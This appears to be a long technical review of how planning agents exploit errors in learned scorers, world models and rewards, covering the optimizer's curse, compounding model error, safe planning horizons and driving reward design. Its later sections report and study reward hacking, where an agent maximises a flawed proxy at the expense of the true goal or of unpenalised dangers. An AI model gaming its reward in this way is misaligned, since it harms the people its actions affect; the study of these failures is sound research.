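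The usual test of a scorer, its accuracy on comparisons kept out of training, did not reveal any of this. Accuracy was between 75 and 97 per cent, and the most accurate scorer, trained on the human drawer labels, was the worst to plan with. Bakshi and Bose traced this to the 55 pairs that the person had called ties. Hard search opened the drawer in six runs out of ten when they put all 300 pairs in their true order, but never when they left out the 55 ties and put the rest in true order. A planner that compares 256 slight variations of one plan depends on the order of close pairs, which people find hardest to judge. In one recorded run, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres in front of the handle without touching it.

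A better check is how well the scores correlate with true returns across the planner's own proposals. One drawer scorer got 88 per cent of held-out comparisons right, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true returns on the proposals. The Hopper scorer had a correlation of only 0.08 for single steps on the labelled data, but 0.66 on the proposals.

Hard search improved window-opening however many labels the scorer had, and with 2,000 program labels it also became safe on the drawer, though not on the plate. The losses on HalfCheetah and the drawer persisted when Bakshi and Bose replaced the true simulator with a learned world model. They also tried a simpler planner that picks the best-scored of N noisy actions. When the scorer was trained on 500 comparisons, picking among 16 or more actions was worse than taking one noisy action without scoring it. All the tasks are simulated,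 the human labels come from two people, and most results average only ten runs.

### How much error a search can tolerate

Bakshi and Bose also prove when a planner can be sure of gaining anything. It starts with N proposals of equal weight and shifts weight towards those with high scores. If wᵢ is the factor by which it multiplies the weight of plan i, the distance it moves is

d = √(average of (wᵢ − 1)²)

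This is zero without any search. Putting all the weight on one plan out of 256 gives √255, or about 16. If σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the proposals, then

true gain ≥ gain in score − σ·d

The two sides of the inequality are equal when the scorer overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight it receives. The gain in score cannot exceed d times the standard deviation of the scores. So once the standard deviation of the errors is as large as that of the scores, no way of shifting the weights guarantees a gain in true value, and the safest choice is not to search.

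Below that threshold, a gentle search tolerates more error than a hard one. The highest of 256 normally distributed scores lies about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, and d is 16 when the planner picks that plan alone. This choice guarantees a gain only if the errors vary less than 2.8/16, or 18 per cent, as much as the scores. If the planner instead spreads the weight evenly over the best quarter of the plans, the average score rises by only 1.27 standard deviations, but d falls to 1.7. A gain is then guaranteed only if the errors vary less than 73 per cent as much as the scores.

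Weights that rise linearly with the score above a cut-off give the best guarantee, with the temperature set so that λ·d = σ. Given the true size of the errors, this rule lost no true return at any of the 2,042 states where Bakshi and Bose tested it. Hard search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but at its worst state in each setting it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations of true return. A planner that chooses again at every step has many chances to meet such a state. The theorem covers the choice among proposals at one moment, but not what happens beyond the planning horizon.

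### When more search helps

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates failures of search from failures of scoring in planners that predict future images. It takes a task with a known solution and calculates the cost the planner would have given that solution. If the solution has a lower cost than every plan the planner tried, the search failed. Otherwise, the scoring failed.

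On PushT, a task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block into place, most failures were search failures, with 29 out of 34 for one world model and 23 out of 28 for another. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, every failure was a scoring failure. The cost function was sound on Metaworld, correctly ordering 98 per cent of the pairs of one successful and one failed plan when Jia and colleagues applied it to the actual outcomes. When they applied it to the model's predictions, it ordered only 25 per cent correctly, which is worse than guessing.

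Making the search four times larger raised the number of PushT tasks solved from 62 to 70 out of 96 with the first model, and from 68 to 70 with the second. On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks. But the number of tasks solved fell from 45 to 43 with the first model, and the rise from 27 to 34 with the second could be due to chance.

The environments differ, so something other than the model's accuracy could explain the contrast. Jia and colleagues therefore kept PushT fixed and degraded only the world models, by storing their numbers with fewer bits. As precision fell, scoring failures replaced search failures.

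Some planners improve a plan gradually instead of sampling many. They calculate how a small change in each action would alter the predicted cost, then adjust the actions to lower it. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) followed such a search from 720 states in which a simulated four-legged robot was crossing a maze. The distance between the target and the state the robot actually reached, measured in the model's internal coordinates, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first ten steps of the search but was 23.4 after 90 steps. The predicted distance kept falling throughout, and the gap between prediction and outcome nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

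Liu and colleagues then used the same model to pick the best of eight plans. It picked the best of eight recorded action sequences 27 per cent of the time, about twice as often as chance. When the eight plans came from the long gradient search, it succeeded 12 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The search had already exploited the differences between plans that the model could detect, and the remaining differences in the model's scores were mostly error.

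In the maze, failure was also associated with less clearance from walls. The planner sets intermediate targets for the robot. On tasks that it solved in some attempts but not others, 14.3 per cent of the targets in failed attempts lay within 0.8 metres of a wall, compared with 7.1 per cent in successful ones. Targets inside a wall made up 2.3 per cent of those in failed attempts and 0.9 per cent of those in successful ones. This is a correlation, and Liu and colleagues did not move the targets to see whether the failures would stop.

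### Collisions that the planner did not predict

The driving planner in *SAFER* compares 135 candidate manoeuvres in each of two rounds, ten times a second. Qu and colleagues tested it on 76 simulated routes and scored each drive on the share of the route completed, with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. A driver trained by imitation scored 0.647. Adding the search gave 0.620, a difference that could be due to chance, but the car completed more of each route and ran red lights more than four times as often. When the planner also penalised predicted collision risk, the score rose to 0.702, and collisions with pedestrians fell from 20.6 to 12.7 per 100 kilometres.

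The risk predictor worked well on recorded crashes by other drivers. From one second before impact, it put the chance of a collision above 50 per cent in at least 95 per cent of cases. The final system itself collided 68 times while moving, but in the last 1.6 seconds its predictor put the chance above 50 per cent for only about one in twenty of those collisions.

Selection would produce this pattern, because a planner that avoids plans with high predicted risk will crash mostly where that risk is underestimated. Qu and colleagues did not test this explanation. The two results also come from different versions of the predictor, and the recorded crashes were part of its training data.

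### A stronger optimiser without extra optimism

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, looked for the same effect and did not find it. A simulated robot drove to a series of goals among hazards, and the run ended when it first touched a hazard. Younger compared pure sampling with successive convexification started from a sampled plan. Successive convexification replaces the planning problem near the current plan with a simpler, convex one, solves that exactly, and repeats from the new plan.

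In Younger's tests, an optimiser that follows the model's slopes exploited the model's errors no more than sampling did, provided it started from a sampled plan. Younger measured exploitation as the return the model predicted for each executed plan minus the return the robot then received. At a horizon of ten steps, the difference was between 2.05 and 2.19 for every planner. It grew with the horizon, but the combined method, which starts successive convexification from a sampled plan, stayed level with sampling. Without the sampled start, successive convexification was the most optimistic planner at the longer horizons. It also had safety violations in 58 per cent of runs, against 21 per cent for the combined method.

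This result is compatible with the others. Younger expected some optimism from every planner, because the model's estimate of long-term value was fitted to the better outcomes in the data, and optimism shared by all plans does not affect which one is chosen. The samplers also searched hard. To use the same computing time, they drew at least 65,536 action sequences per round, and each action had only two components, force and turning. The study therefore compares two strong optimisers and provides little evidence about how strong optimisers compare with weak ones.

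Younger also varied the clearance that the planner had to keep according to the model. On the easier course, violations fell from 57 per cent of runs with no margin to 7 per cent with half a metre. The return peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 10 centimetres and fell to 0.6 with half a metre. On a course with ten hazards and ten breakable vases, violations fell from 37 per cent to 13 per cent at margins of 10 and 20 centimetres, then rose to 43 per cent at half a metre. The planner often found no plan that satisfied so wide a margin, and on 26 per cent of steps the optimiser settled on a plan that still broke the limit.

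This kind of margin helps when a search favours overrated plans, because it covers any overestimate of distance up to its width, whichever plan the search picks. Each of these rates comes from 30 runs, with one trained model per course.

### What the remedies need to know

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If plans of this kind have an average value m and a variance v, and the estimate has an error variance s², the corrected value is

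m + (v/(v + s²))·(estimate − m)

When every plan has the same m, v and s, this removes the expected disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged. When some estimates are less reliable than others, it can also change which plan is chosen. For the hundred ordinary and hundred unfamiliar plans from earlier, with m = 0 and v = 4, the best ordinary estimate shrinks from 2.51 to 2.0 and the best unfamiliar one from 4.52 to 1.4, so the planner now picks the ordinary plan. To make this correction, the planner needs information about which of its estimates are unreliable.

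Engineers often estimate a network's errors by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, disagreement understated the true errors by a factor of up to 2.8, because networks trained on the same labels share mistakes. Subtracting one standard deviation of disagreement from each score restored the drawer task to ten successes out of ten with the program's labels, but to only one with the human labels.

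Another remedy is to average plans known to be good, without using the model to choose among them. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues executed the average of the 30 most similar recorded demonstrations and solved 127. When the world model chose among the same 30, they solved at most 87. Averaging needs plenty of demonstrations and the position where the hand should end up. Without that position, it solved only 13. Averaging also fails where the route has to be precise. In a task with a single door in a wall, it solved 3 of 64 cases, because the demonstrations passed through the door at different times. Averaging a path to the left of a pillar with a path to the right likewise produces a path that runs into the pillar.

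A planner can also search only near a policy that already works. Liu and colleagues drew their plans from a network trained on recorded behaviour, improved each plan with five gradient steps, and penalised moves away from the starting point. The robot completed 89 per cent of its maze tasks this way, compared with 68 per cent using the long search, and needed about one twenty-sixth of the computation. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-rated share of a trusted policy's actions, use a similar idea.

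How far the planner may move depends on how good its scores are. Bakshi and Bose's rule estimates how good they are from 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, ranked independently of the scorer. With the true ranking, the planner kept 86 to 94 per cent of the cloned policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks and succeeded in every run. For the scorer trained on human labels, the rule switched the search off. On the window task, where hard search helps, the rule's caution reduced the return somewhat.

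A real robot has no access to the true ranking. When the author who had labelled the training data also ranked the 100 pairs, the rule put too much weight on the scorer, and the drawer opened in only five of ten runs. It opened in all ten when the rule used the other author's rankings, and also when it used the labeller's rankings with a calculation that allowed for ties. The rule cannot detect a mistake that the scorer and the person ranking the pairs share.

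The largest gain came from labelling the planner's own behaviour. Bakshi and Bose spent half of a 500-label budget on clips of it, which raised the return of hard search on the drawer from 504 to 834. Adding the penalty for disagreement raised the return to 975, above the cloned policy's 898. This method requires someone who can judge the behaviour, and in driving the planner has to be allowed to crash. Qu and colleagues retrained a planner in simulation, where a million steps on its own driving raised its score from 0.702 to 0.768. The score did not improve in the two towns where the planner had not driven during retraining.

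## How far ahead can a planner trust an imperfect model?

Considering more plans gives the planner more chances to find an overrated one. Planning further ahead also gives each error more time to grow. Most world models predict one step at a time, so to look several steps ahead, the planner feeds each prediction back into the model, and a wrong prediction becomes the starting point for the next one.

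### How small errors grow

Suppose the robot on the quay pulls towards the water, turning by 0.1 degrees with every metre, and its world model leaves this out. After one metre, the predicted position is off by less than a millimetre. But the predicted heading is also wrong, and the model starts the next metre from that heading, so the position error grows with the square of the distance. It reaches 9 centimetres after 10 metres and 35 centimetres after 20, which is more than the robot's clearance of 30.

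How fast errors grow depends on what the world does to a small difference between two states. If the model adds an error of at most u at each step, and the dynamics multiply any existing difference by at most L, then after H steps

error ≤ u·(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = u·(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rate of growth. If the one-step error is 1 centimetre and L is 0.8, as it might be for a ball settling into a bowl, the total error never exceeds 5 centimetres. If L is 1, the errors add up to 30 centimetres after 30 steps. If L is 1.2, as it might be for a stick balanced on its end, the total passes 30 centimetres at step 11. Halving the one-step error delays this only to step 15, whereas with L at 1 it would double the number of steps needed to reach 30 centimetres.

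A model's accuracy over a few steps can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy over many. *HaM-World* (2026) compares a new learned world model with an established one, TD-MPC2, on four simulated control tasks. The new model had the smaller error on all four tasks after three and five steps, but on none after 20. On one task its error rose from 0.72 after three steps to 11.55 after 20, while TD-MPC2's rose only from 3.48 to 3.90. The study's planners looked no more than seven steps ahead, and at seven steps the new model was still more accurate on three of the four tasks.

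### The simulation lemma

An error in a predicted position matters to the planner only if it changes the predicted reward. Kearns and Singh's simulation lemma, from 2002, limits how large that change can be. It takes one policy and compares its value in two MDPs, for example the real world and the planner's model of it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let r be the largest error in the reward for a single step, and d the largest share of probability that the model gives to the wrong next states. (If the true chance of a slip is 5 per cent and the model puts it at 0.1 per cent, d is at least 0.049.) In the form that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, start from, the two values differ by at most

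r/(1 − g) + g·d/(1 − g)²

With the effective horizon h = 1/(1 − g) and a correct reward, this becomes

difference in value ≤ d·h·(h − 1)

The bound grows with the square of the horizon because a longer horizon adds more steps where the prediction can go wrong, and each mistake can affect more later rewards.

Lobel and Parr showed that the lemma overcounts at long horizons. It lets the model misplace a further share d of the probability at every step, as if none of it were already in the wrong place. With d at 0.01, the model would have misplaced all the probability after 100 steps and twice all of it after 200. They instead track the share on which the two MDPs still agree. Each step preserves at least 1 − d of that share, so at least 37 per cent remains after 100 steps and 13 per cent after 200. With a correct reward, their bound works out as

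difference in value ≤ d·h·(h − 1)/(1 + d·(h − 1))

For d = 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Effective horizon | Largest possible value | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The new bound makes little difference at ten steps. At 1,000 steps, the old bound is useless because no value can be off by more than 1,000 anyway. The new bound allows an error of up to 909, which is still too large to be reassuring.

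Nobody can improve the new bound without further assumptions, because one pair of MDPs reaches it exactly. In the first, a policy collects a reward of 1 at every step forever, while in the second, each step has a probability d of leading to a state with no reward that the policy can never leave. The lemma's worst case is thus an irreversible failure that the model leaves out, like the fall into the canal.

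A planner can lose up to twice the bound on the model's error in a policy's value, because the model may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the one the planner picks. The optimizer's curse makes the overestimate likely.

### When the model ranks two policies the wrong way round

Because only errors that change the ranking affect the planner's choice, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation through rankings, in the same form as an earlier definition for misspecified rewards. A model is exploitable if there are two policies A and B such that

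true value of A > true value of B, but predicted value of B > predicted value of A

The model that underrates the chance of a fall fits this definition, since it ranks the quay above the courtyard.

Such reversals turn out to be almost unavoidable. Suppose the robot may choose any distance from the water, the best distance is really 80 centimetres, and the model puts it at 50. Between the two, moving away from the water improves the true value and lowers the predicted one, so the model ranks any two distances in that range the wrong way round. The paper proves something similar for every set of policies that contains at least one policy together with all slight variations of its action probabilities. On such a set, a model either ranks every pair of policies as the real world does or is exploitable. (The theorem leaves out the case where all policies are equally good.)

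The proof is based on which small changes to a policy improve its value. If the direction of steepest improvement differs between the model and the real world, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, so the two rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. If the directions agree throughout a region, the rankings must agree everywhere, because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and such functions can't match in one region and differ in another. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't rule out these reversals.

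The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it proves only that a reversed pair exists, not that the planner will choose from it or lose much by doing so. For example, a robot that keeps 60 centimetres from the water when 61 would be slightly better counts as exploitation.

The paper therefore adds a tolerance e and ignores reversals unless A is better by more than e in reality and B is better by more than e in the model. For that to happen, the model has to misjudge at least one of the two policies by more than e. Lobel and Parr's bound excludes such an error as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

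H = ((1 + e) + √((1 − e)² + 4e/d))/2

The paper calls H the safe horizon. If e is 1, the most reward that a single step can bring, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√d:

| Model error d | Safe horizon for e = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 steps |
| 0.001 | about 33 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps |

Cutting a model's error tenfold extends how far ahead a planner can trust it only about threefold. A discount factor of 0.99, which corresponds to 100 steps, requires a model that assigns no more than about 0.01% of the probability to the wrong next states, whatever the current state.

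Even these numbers are too optimistic for safety, because the formula assumes rewards between 0 and 1. On the quay, the penalty for a fall is 2,000 seconds, so after rescaling to that range, a tolerance of 1 would allow reversals worth an entire fall. Excluding reversals worth more than 30 seconds requires a tolerance of 0.015, which cuts the safe horizon for d = 0.001 from 33 steps to four.

However, most models do better than the worst case. In two small examples with an effective horizon of ten steps, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem could only exclude reversals above 8.79 and 8.52. The worst-modelled action in the worst-modelled state sets d, even if no sensible policy would reach that state. The theorem also covers only finitely many states. If a model predicts one exact position and is a millimetre off, it has put all the probability in the wrong place, so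 d is 1 and the formula allows two steps at e = 1. Engineers therefore can't simply use the formula to set a robot's planning horizon.

### Planning less far ahead

The usual advice is to plan less far ahead when the model is poor. It goes back mainly to Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They credit a 2009 paper by Petrik and Scherrer with showing that a short horizon can help when the model is a simplification, and they extended the idea to models estimated from limited data. Suppose the task has an effective horizon of h_true, the planner uses a shorter horizon h, and no reward exceeds 1. With high probability,

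loss ≤ (h_true − h) + 2h²·s

The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards. In the second term, s is the sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of observations per action. With little data, the second term dominates and a short horizon gives the smaller bound.

Jiang and colleagues compare planning too far ahead with an imperfect model to overfitting, where a statistical model with too much freedom fits the noise in its data. A planner that counts only the next reward will choose the same policy whatever the transition probabilities are. With a long enough horizon, almost any policy can be best under some set of probabilities, so random errors in the estimates affect the planner's choice far more.

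One experiment used 1,000 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The planner estimated each model from between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps. The discount factor that gave the best policy averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. That range corresponds to an effective horizon of two or three steps, compared with 100 for the true discount factor. In another experiment, a tree-search planner had an accurate simulator but a limited number of simulations. A medium search depth worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

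These experiments measure average reward, and a random MDP has few actions with lasting consequences. A vehicle with weak brakes is a harder test. Suppose the quay robot is heading straight for the water at one metre per second on wet stone, where it can brake at only half a metre per second squared, and its planner looks one second ahead. At 90 centimetres from the edge, the planner correctly predicts that full braking will keep the robot on the quay for the next second. In that second the robot covers 75 centimetres and slows to half a metre per second. It needs another 25 centimetres to stop but has only 15. A planner that looked two seconds ahead, the time the robot needs to stop, would have predicted the fall and braked earlier.

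Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, generalises this. Among fixed obstacles, a horizon as long as the stopping time is enough, but moving obstacles require a longer one. If something approaches at speed w and doesn't stop, a robot with speed v and braking power a needs a gap of (v + w)²/2a to brake and then back away at speed w. On dry stone, with both moving at one metre per second, that gap is one metre, compared with 25 centimetres for a fixed obstacle. Fraichard argues that no finite horizon is safe in general, because a collision can become unavoidable long before it happens.

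Fraichard examined an automated wheelchair, tested in the station concourse in Ulm, that ignored possible collisions more than a set time ahead. Neither the wheelchair nor the museum guide robots he examined had noticeable collision problems, but he suspects this was only because the people around them got out of the way.

Braking time sets a minimum horizon, while model error limits how far ahead the predictions are useful. If the planner works in steps of a tenth of a second, the two seconds the robot needs to stop on wet stone are 20 steps, but the safe horizon for d = 0.01 and e = 1 is 11. The comparison is rough, because a discount factor gradually reduces the weight of later rewards instead of cutting them off. Shortening the horizon would make matters worse here, but driving at half the speed would help, since the robot would then need only ten steps to stop.

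A lower discount factor also reduces the weight a planner gives to distant hazards. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, a fall 20 steps away counts for only 15 per cent of its full penalty.

The planning horizon can vary from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that learns how quickly the model's errors accumulate around each state and sets the horizon accordingly. This made policy learning considerably more efficient. The drawback for safety is that the horizon becomes shortest where the model is worst, so the robot would look less far ahead on an unfamiliar wet quay, where it needs more warning than usual.

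Many planners also add an estimate of the costs beyond the horizon, so that a short plan can still take account of a distant danger. Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter (2023), in *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems*, studied how far ahead such a planner should look when both the model and the estimate are wrong. Their performance bound suggests that in many cases the best horizon is either a single step or as long as possible, depending on which of the two errors is larger. Jiang and colleagues found that medium horizons were best, but in a different setting. Shi and colleagues consider linear systems with quadratic costs, no obstacles or limits, and a controller that replans at every step.

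### What replanning can correct

The main reply to worries about compounding error is that a robot that replans often can rely mostly on short predictions. If the quay robot measures its position and heading after every metre, it drifts less than a millimetre towards the water between plans. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists this kind of return to observed evidence among the useful remedies for compounding error, but adds that none of them eliminates it.

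Replanning corrects the estimate of the state but leaves the model unchanged. If the model underestimates the danger of wet stone, the next plan will repeat the error and the robot will stay on the quay. Replanning can also come too late. It can't help a robot that has already fallen into the canal, or one that needs a metre to brake and has only 90 centimetres, even if it replans a thousand times a second. Replanning therefore works well against drift but poorly for irreversible steps, where the prediction has to be right before the robot acts.

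Observing more often doesn't always improve performance. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) varies how many actions a robot carries out before it takes a new observation. With only 100 demonstrations, a policy did best when it carried out four actions at a time, even though its demonstrator had reacted only to the present state. With more data, compounding error had much less influence on the best interval, and it mattered less than whether the demonstrator's actions also depended on the past. These policies imitate demonstrations instead of planning with a world model, so the result is only indirect evidence about planners.

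### Which errors matter

The bounds above treat all errors alike. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested how much it matters where an error falls. In their simulated grid, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe two coloured lights and two moving objects that have no effect on the task.

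To make world models with known errors, researchers added random noise to the true simulator, in varying amounts for the relevant and the irrelevant numbers. The planner compared all 256 sequences of four actions and replanned after every step. Two of the models had almost the same total prediction error. The agent reached the goal in 97 per cent of attempts with the first, whose error of 0.151 was nearly all in irrelevant numbers, but in 37 per cent with the second, whose error of 0.152 was mostly in relevant numbers. Across 55 models, success had a correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error in the relevant numbers alone.

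By definition, errors the planner never reads can't affect its choice, as Wang, Fan and Huang acknowledge. Their experiment shows how badly the usual measure can mislead. Noise in the relevant numbers did more damage the further ahead the planner looked, while noise in the irrelevant ones was harmless at every depth. At the two higher noise levels, the agent succeeded more often when the noise persisted strongly from one step to the next than when it was independent at each step. This fits the idea that replanning compensates for part of a steady offset.

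Which model errors matter depends on the task. In a second version of the grid, the colour of one light determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a deadly hazard. A model with noise in that colour had a lower total error than a model with noise in the other light, 0.310 against 0.333. In the original task, agents using either model succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts. In the new task, the agent using the model with the lower total error walked into the hazard in 35 of 240 attempts, and its success rate fell to 82 per cent.

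A low average error can also hide a failure to predict a rare event. One network learned from 12,000 random moves, which seldom included picking up the key. It predicted whether the agent was carrying the key with slightly lower average error than a network trained on better data. But it had never learned that the agent picks up the key on reaching it, so every plan that went through the door looked hopeless, and the agent never reached the goal. A robot trained mostly on dry days could have the same gap in its model of wet stone.

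The error in the relevant numbers is also an average, and it did not correctly rank the learned models. The network with the lowest relevant error succeeded in only 4 per cent of attempts, because its predictions drifted into states unlike its training data. Giving extra weight to key pickups and door openings during training produced the best learned model, which succeeded in 79 per cent. Wang, Fan and Huang also tried to estimate from data which numbers matter, but the estimate put about 40 per cent of the weight on irrelevant ones. For now, someone has to know in advance which parts of the state determine whether a plan is safe.

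## What happens when the reward omits a danger or prices it too low?

Someone also has to decide which dangers the reward should penalize, and by how much. In the canal example, omitting the penalty for a fall or setting it too low was enough to send the robot along the quay.

Designers can also penalize an easier-to-measure proxy that accompanies the danger only in familiar conditions. If a robot on a quay is penalized for crossing a yellow line along the edge, but not for falling in, it will stay away from the edge only until snow covers the line.

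In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe a missing penalty and a faulty proxy in the same system. They trained simulated cars by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars, on a map of Tartu in Estonia. The reward had no penalty for running a stop sign, because the map did not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. On test routes in CARLA, a driving simulator, the cars often broke the stop-sign rule. In 62 per cent of the 117 violations they reviewed, there was nobody to give way to. In 24 per cent the car gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14 per cent it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

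The reward penalised cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, as a proxy for running the light. The line spans only the lane entering the junction, so some cars drove round it through the oncoming lane. This explained about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations reviewed. Most of the others probably arose because CARLA also penalises cars that have crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

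### How the price sets the margin

Suppose the quay robot may choose any distance x from the water, in metres, and each extra metre adds 10 seconds to the trip. The chance of a fall is 5 per cent at the very edge and drops tenfold with every 70 centimetres. If a fall costs P seconds, the planner minimises

10x + P × 0.05 × 10^(−x/0.7)

and the best distance is

x = 0.7 × log₁₀(0.0164 × P)

With the correct penalty of 2,000 for falling in, the robot keeps 1.06 metres from the water. With a penalty of 200, it keeps 0.36 metres away, and its chance of falling rises from 0.15 to 1.5 per cent. With any penalty below about 61, it walks along the edge, as it would if the reward omitted the fall. The formula assumes that the risk decreases gradually with distance. Hao's flat collision penalty had little effect on clearance because the arm's risk dropped to almost nothing just outside the pillar.

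Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the definition that the one for exploitable world models follows. A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies A and B such that

true value of A > true value of B, but proxy value of B > proxy value of A

A price of 200 fits this definition, because the two rewards rank any two distances between 36 centimetres and 1.06 metres in opposite orders.

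If the robot can choose only between the original quay and courtyard routes, with a 5 per cent chance of a fall on the quay, any fall penalty above 600 ranks them correctly, so a proxy reward can be far off and do no harm. Skalse and colleagues proved that this is no longer true when the planner may choose among all policies, including those that pick actions at random. The proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally. Otherwise, some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. As with world models, such a reversal may be harmless in practice.

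### Why unmentioned things get worse

Strong optimisation can make things worse when the reward omits a danger, even though the planner has no reason to seek that danger out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) explains why, using a model in which people want more of several attributes of the world but the reward includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared, limited resource. The optimiser first uses up whatever is spare. It can then raise the rewarded attributes only by taking resources from the others, and it continues until those are as low as the world permits.

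Suppose the robot has 100 units of battery energy for a trip, to divide between its motors (x) and a lamp that makes it visible to cyclists (y). The true value is √x + √y, but the reward counts only √x. The robot starts with 25 units for each, which gives a true value of 10. Raising x to 75 uses the 50 spare units and lifts the true value to 13.7. Any further increase in x takes energy from the lamp and lowers the true value. When the motors get all 100 units, the reward is at its maximum, but the lamp is off and the true value has fallen back to 10.

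The loss is limited in this example, but a true value of ln x + ln y would fall without limit as the lamp faded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when an incomplete reward can lead to unlimited losses. Roughly, the attributes it omits must be able to fall very far, and gains in the others must not be able to make up for that fall.

The argument depends on the shared limit. If the lamp had its own battery, rewarding speed would not take power from it. Clearance and time usually share a limit, because the robot gives up one to get more of the other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the unmentioned attributes near their starting values, or letting people revise the reward during optimisation. In the battery example, leaving the lamp at 25 units would preserve nearly all the possible value.

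### A test for the price of a crash

In early research on learned driving, rewards often penalized crashes too lightly. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications in which cars learned to drive by reinforcement learning. Of the ten they examined in detail, nine gave enough information to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. In seven of those nine, the car that crashed received the higher reward.

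The reward in the paper that introduced CARLA paid 1 for each metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 for total collision damage. Another paid the car its speed in kilometres per hour every tenth of a second, which makes 600 a second at 60 km/h. Hitting a pedestrian cost 100, as much as the car earned in a sixth of a second. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards.)

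A second test shows how much risk a reward tolerates. It finds the share p of successful trips at which driving and staying parked score equally:

score(parked) = p × score(arrives) + (1 − p) × score(crashes halfway)

For each trip that ends in a crash there are then p/(1 − p) successful ones. A crashed trip covers half the distance, so

kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

For example, a 2018 reward for crossing junctions subtracted 0.01 for each 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and added 1 for arriving. A successful crossing took about four seconds and scored 0.8. A car that stayed parked for the full 20 seconds scored −1, and one that crashed halfway scored −10.1. Driving therefore scores better on average than staying parked when the chance of crossing safely is above p = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835. On a 20-metre crossing, that threshold corresponds to a crash about every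 110 metres. The collision penalty equals the penalty for 200 seconds of waiting, as did the penalty for the fall on the quay, which was also too small.

Even the strictest of the nine rewards reached this point at one crash per 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

One argument for low collision penalties is that a beginner crashes constantly, so under a high penalty it scores better by standing still and can get stuck doing that. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but answer that the true reward describes the task and shouldn't depend on how well the learner currently drives. A penalty that suits a beginner would also be too low for a good driver. To keep the learner from getting stuck, they suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with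 a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

Designers often chose penalties by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward until the policy drove satisfactorily. A penalty chosen this way gets the learner to drive, but it may have little to do with how bad a crash is.

Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money instead. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth 20 dollars, preventing a death is worth 580,000 hours. Even if only one collision in a thousand were fatal, deaths alone would make a collision equivalent to losing 580 hours, compared with 200 seconds in the junction reward.

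They are also wary of rewarding good habits, such as staying in the middle of the lane or keeping away from other cars, because a habit can conflict with the outcome people want. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian. Hao's proximity penalty is open to the same objection, although it did widen the arm's safety margin.

### Driving rewards from 2025 and 2026

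The same test works on newer rewards. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained driving policies by self-play with a simple and a complex reward. Both pay 1 for reaching the goal. At speed v, in metres per second, a collision costs 0.5 + 0.1v in the simple version and 3 + 0.1v in the complex one. Suppose a trip is 100 metres long and the car drives at 10 metres per second. With the complex reward, a crash scores −4, so

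0 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4), and p = 0.8

The reward therefore favours driving as long as the car covers at least (4 + 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.45 kilometres per crash.

Sisask and colleagues give a reward of 0.25 for each of up to eight waypoints and a penalty of at most 1 + 0.1v for a collision, where v is the car's speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second, eight waypoints five seconds apart make a trip of 400 metres. A car that crashes halfway at that speed has collected a reward of 1 and receives a penalty of at most 2.

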